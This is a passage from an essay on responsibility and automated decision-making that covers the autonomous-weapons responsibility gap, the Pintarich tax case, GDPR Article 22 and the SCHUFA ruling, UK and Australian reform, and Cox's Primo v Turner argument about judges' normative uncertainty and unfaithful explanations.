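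Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Dombrovszki illustrates it with a hypothetical weapon that mistakenly destroys a village of civilians. Its programmers worked in teams, and few understood the whole system. Some of the code may have come from a self-driving car project whose developers never knew that an army would use it. The commander who deployed the weapon may have known less than the programmers about how it would react. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

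Others doubt that the gap is so wide or so important. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for wrongful killings by these weapons. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, take the crucial question to be whether the weapons would distribute the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible.

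Moor suggested in 1979 that because computers bear no moral responsibility for what they cause, the people who use them have a continuing duty to question their use. He feared that economic pressure would discourage them from doing so. A bank's staff may be unable to predict which applicants a learning model will wrongly refuse next year, but they can predict that the model will change. If the bank does not check it, the bank is negligent, as the forgetful officer was. This closes much of the responsibility gap, leaving cases in which everyone took reasonable care and something terrible happened anyway. Such cases also occur without machines, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van.

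Consciousness alone would not make the bank's model blameworthy for a wrongful refusal. Dogs are conscious, but it is usually wrong to blame a dog for a bite, and its owner is held responsible instead. The model would also have to understand what it was doing to the applicant and be able to do otherwise. If it met those conditions, the applicant would have someone to resent. If it could also suffer, Sparrow's worry that a machine can't be meaningfully punished would be weaker.

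That would raise the new question of what people owe the model. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that a being can matter morally because it is autonomous, even if nothing can be good or bad for it. If he is right, deleting an autonomous model as a punishment would need a justification, whether or not the model could feel anything. He notes, however, that on some plausible views autonomy itself requires phenomenal consciousness.

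The people who built and used a conscious model would also keep their responsibilities. A bank that hires a conscious loan officer still has to check her work and correct her mistakes. A conscious model might sincerely regret refusing the woman who lost her house, but it would have no money to compensate her, so she would still have to seek compensation from the bank.

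## Does the law require a decision-maker to deliberate?

Courts often have to settle whether something was a decision, because people's rights depend on the answer. A tax office that has decided to waive a debt may be unable to collect it later. If a computer's output counts as a decision, the person it affects may be able to challenge it. An Australian court settled the question by considering what had gone on in an official's mind, whereas under European law the answer depends mostly on how the output affects the person.

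### A letter the official never read

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Federal Court of Australia case, began in November 2014, when the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich, who was late with his tax, a bill for $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 of this was tax and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the request with Pintarich by telephone and noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to show his bank.

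Celantano typed details into one of the office's letter templates. The computer system produced a letter, which the office sent without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a payout figure that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The office later refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90. After further requests, it waived part of that amount in May 2016.

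Pintarich asked the court to set aside the 2016 decision. Both sides accepted that if the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014, it could not decide the matter again. The case therefore depended on whether the office had made a decision when it sent the letter. Pintarich lost before a single judge in 2017 and appealed to a panel of three.

Two of the three, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter, on its natural reading, meant the office was accepting the lump sum in full settlement. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000. Nobody else had considered the request. Although the letter was an outward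 act, nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed, so there was no decision and the office could still collect the interest.

The two judges admitted that this might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable. They thought such cases would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

The third judge, Justice Kerr, thought his colleagues had misapplied *Semunigus*, the earlier case from which they took the two requirements. In that case, a member of a refugee tribunal had signed his decision hours before the applicant's adviser sent in new arguments. Everyone agreed that the member had made up his mind, but they disputed when his decision became final. The judge who described how decisions are made therefore did not need to consider whether a decision could exist without a mental process.

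Kerr accepted that decisions usually involve such a process, but argued that some do not. In one case, two organisations applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one application, the council also refused the other, whether or not anyone thought about refusing it. A court order also takes effect even if, because of a slip, it isn't what the judge intended. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking.

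Kerr's own test was whether the act arose within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had authority over the request and meant to send a letter about it. A tax demand issued by a dog catcher would fail the test, and people could ignore it. Kerr warned that under the majority's rule, agencies could disown a letter by arguing that it did not match an official's thoughts. He also thought the rule was becoming outdated, because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

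The tax statute gives the majority's position some support, because it allows officials to waive this kind of interest only if they are satisfied of certain things, such as special circumstances. Celantano was not satisfied of anything. But that could make the letter a faulty decision rather than no decision. A court can set aside a faulty decision, and the tax office chose not to argue for this. Kerr's view is more convincing where someone relies on an official letter, because the recipient can't know what the sender was thinking.

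The ruling leaves open whether agencies can sometimes be held to their letters. During the appeal, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter created a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. He did, but all three judges refused to consider these arguments because he had not raised them at trial, where the office might have called different evidence. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that in October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

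The majority's test resembles the episode version of the benchmark but is less demanding. The trial judge had required "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", whereas the appeal judges required only a mental process that reached a conclusion. A loan officer who refuses an application at a glance would pass, but a scoring model would pass only if a program can have a mental process. If it can't, and a government agency uses only a computer to refuse someone a benefit, that person may have no decision to challenge. Huggins warns that unless the law adapts, people harmed by automated errors may have few remedies.

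### When a statute makes a computer's output a decision

Parliament can avoid this problem by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. Kerr cites section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies, in areas such as immigration and veterans' affairs. In a later review, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the national information regulator (OAIC) examined 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions.

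Under these provisions, courts must treat the computer's output as if the responsible official had made the decision. The provisions don't specify how the computer must produce that output, so even a lookup table could make a legally binding decision, whether or not it meets philosophers' criteria for deciding.

The rules for drafting such laws do distinguish between kinds of decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision itself under legislation. It adds that Senate committees will check whether a proposed law would let a system make discretionary or evaluative decisions, or apply fixed criteria where an official should consider each case on its merits.

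Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* describes a bill that would go further. It would reportedly allow automation of discretion, evaluative judgements and "formation of state of mind" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. If that description is accurate, the law could attribute to a computer the state of mind that Celantano lacked. This would settle who is legally bound by the output, but it would not be evidence that the computer had a state of mind.

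Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, although a public inquiry recommended one in 2023. The inquiry examined Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. The government consulted the public on reform between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it was still planning a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

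On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation and give humans the power to override a computer's decision. The government was unlikely to support it, according to an article on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

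### Europe asks about effects

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. The law seems to have had little practical effect, according to Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). The main European rule on automated decisions is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018.

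Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

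In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as a decision under this article. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied scores and its customers decided what to do with them.

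The court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, people would lose protection, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

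Like the Australian tax office, SCHUFA denied having made a decision, although other people acted on what it had issued. The Australian court accepted this argument because no official had reached a conclusion. The European court rejected it because of how much the score affected the applicant, and did not ask whether anyone at SCHUFA had thought about her. The courts were interpreting different laws, so their rulings don't contradict each other, but the European ruling shows that the law can define a decision without referring to anyone's mind.

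In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A bank could easily provide that information for the example scoring model. The explanation has to describe what the system did, whether or not the system deliberated.

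### How much human involvement is enough?

Human involvement still matters under Article 22, which applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Suppose the loan officer sees each of the model's refusals on a screen and clicks "confirm" without reading the application. She is conscious of every click, but she adds nothing to the decisions. Under 2018 guidance from European regulators, she would count as involved only if her review were meaningful, for instance if she considered other factors. Huq points out that the GDPR does not explain how to judge the quality of a review.

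Wisconsin's highest court faced a similar problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed a judge to see a defendant's computer-generated risk score, but not to treat it as the determining factor in whether the defendant could be supervised safely in the community. But a judge who agreed with the score every time could still claim to have considered all the other factors.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the amended law, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

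The same Act made automated decisions easier to use. Organisations can generally make such decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewording the EU's Article 22, partly to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

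The British safeguards resemble the capacity version of the benchmark, applied to the whole organisation. An organisation can let a model refuse an application by itself as long as a person will consider the case if the applicant asks. A regulator could check whether that person has the time, information and authority to change the result, and how often she changes it, without measuring how consciously she deliberates.

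### A human decision or a better one?

It is less clear why anyone should have a right to human involvement. Huq considers four possible justifications: human decisions might be more accurate; people might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons; machines might fail to reason properly or to treat people as individuals; and automation might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power. He concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision.

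His most troubling example is Catherine Taylor, an American who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. No one discovered the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to show why people need a human to turn to, but human review might rescue only the applicants whose cases someone happens to examine closely. Correcting the system could help everyone it would otherwise misjudge.

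Huq also argues that humans are involved in every machine decision, because people choose the data and the goal. Someone who demands a human decision therefore wants a human involved at a particular time, after the machine has dealt with her case. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, with protections for fair procedure, privacy and equality. He would not use machines where there is nothing suitable for them to predict, or where a decision requires moral judgement. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Cary Coglianese similarly argues that people have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

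The legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, illustrates this position with animals on the road. Drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels, because swerving may put the car in a ditch. That rule is dangerous with kangaroos, and a person may be better than a self-driving car at realising this. But if kangaroos are rare and people often swerve for squirrels, the self-driving car could still be safer overall. This argument judges legal decisions by their outcomes, so it has the same limits as outcome records. Cox objects that even a perfect record wouldn't help people who don't know which outcomes they should want.

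### Primo v. Turner

Cox calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. She uses it against both sides of the debate. Defenders of human judges often say that people are owed an explanation that matches the reasons behind a decision (a "faithful" explanation, in the terms used for reasoning traces), and that complex machines can't give one. Cox argues that good human judges can't always give one either.

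Her main example is an imaginary case in which Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, sees an empty self-driving car speeding out of control towards a crowded junction. Turner can exploit a flaw in its software to make it turn right, but a cyclist called Primo is there. She does it, the car hits Primo, and the people at the junction are safe. Primo sues her, and Turner relies on public necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to prevent a public disaster.

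The judge thinks each of two theories of what he ought to do has a 50% chance of being right. On the first, public necessity does not excuse Turner from paying Primo, because she used his body as a mere means of saving others. On the second, the defence is complete and Primo gets nothing. Each theory implies that the case has an obvious answer and that getting it wrong would be serious.

Cox has no reason to prefer either ruling, so he thinks he can rationally toss a coin. If the coin favours Turner, Cox must then decide whether to mention the toss in his written opinion.

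| Ruling | If the first theory is right | If the second theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, admitting the coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

If the judge admits the coin toss, his ruling is certain to contain a mistake, because neither theory treats the case as a matter of chance. If he omits it and writes only that public necessity is a complete defence, he has a 50% chance of issuing exactly the right ruling, so a rational judge omits it. His explanation is then unfaithful, even though he deliberated consciously, knows precisely why he ruled as he did and is not hiding any prejudice.

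Cox argues that the same problem arises without a coin. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the judge is 90% confident in the second theory and 10% confident in the first. If the second theory is right, making Turner pay is a small mistake, with a loss of 1. If the first is right, leaving Primo without compensation is a grave mistake, with a loss of 20. Ruling for Turner therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and ruling for Primo has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A judge who minimises expected loss rules for Primo, on a theory he thinks is probably false. He again has reason not to explain this reasoning in his opinion.

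The same numbers illustrate a problem with a machine that follows one theory. Cox imagines "Chief Justice Robot", a program that reads both sides' arguments and issues rulings according to fixed rules. If its designers build in the theory they find most plausible, which is the second, it will rule for Turner however grave a mistake that would be under the first theory. Even if it applies the second theory correctly, the designers' doubts about that theory have no effect on the ruling. Calling the result a "better decision" assumes that the designers already knew which theory was right.

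The first half of Cox's argument depends on the claim that, under both theories, a judge is wrong to admit doubt in an opinion. But judges sometimes do admit it, as the majority in *Pintarich* did when they conceded that the tax office's letter could be interpreted in more than one way. Cox accepts that judges may disclose their uncertainty, but thinks that doing so has a drawback. If good judging requires enough candour to outweigh that drawback, a human judge could give a faithful explanation after all. Her argument therefore shows that conscious deliberation doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, but not that faithful explanations are impossible in hard cases.

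The second half works best against programs with fixed rules. A programmer could give a machine both theories, a probability for each and an estimate of the stakes, and it could do the calculation above without being aware of anything. Cox discusses engineers trying to build machines that remain uncertain about their goals. She acknowledges a harder problem, which human judges also face. Rival theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, so nothing may justify the numbers 1 and 20. She also doubts that a system trained to predict judges' decisions would reliably handle their uncertainty in a principled way.

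Cox thinks lawmakers should ask how many cases a single choice should settle. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate in an emergency, so its designers have to choose a rule in advance. Courts, by contrast, may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time. A bank that sets a 15% cut-off decides once, for every applicant, how to balance profit against the harm of refusing reliable people. If the bank is unsure about that balance, it could let applicants near the cut-off argue their case to someone who can make exceptions.
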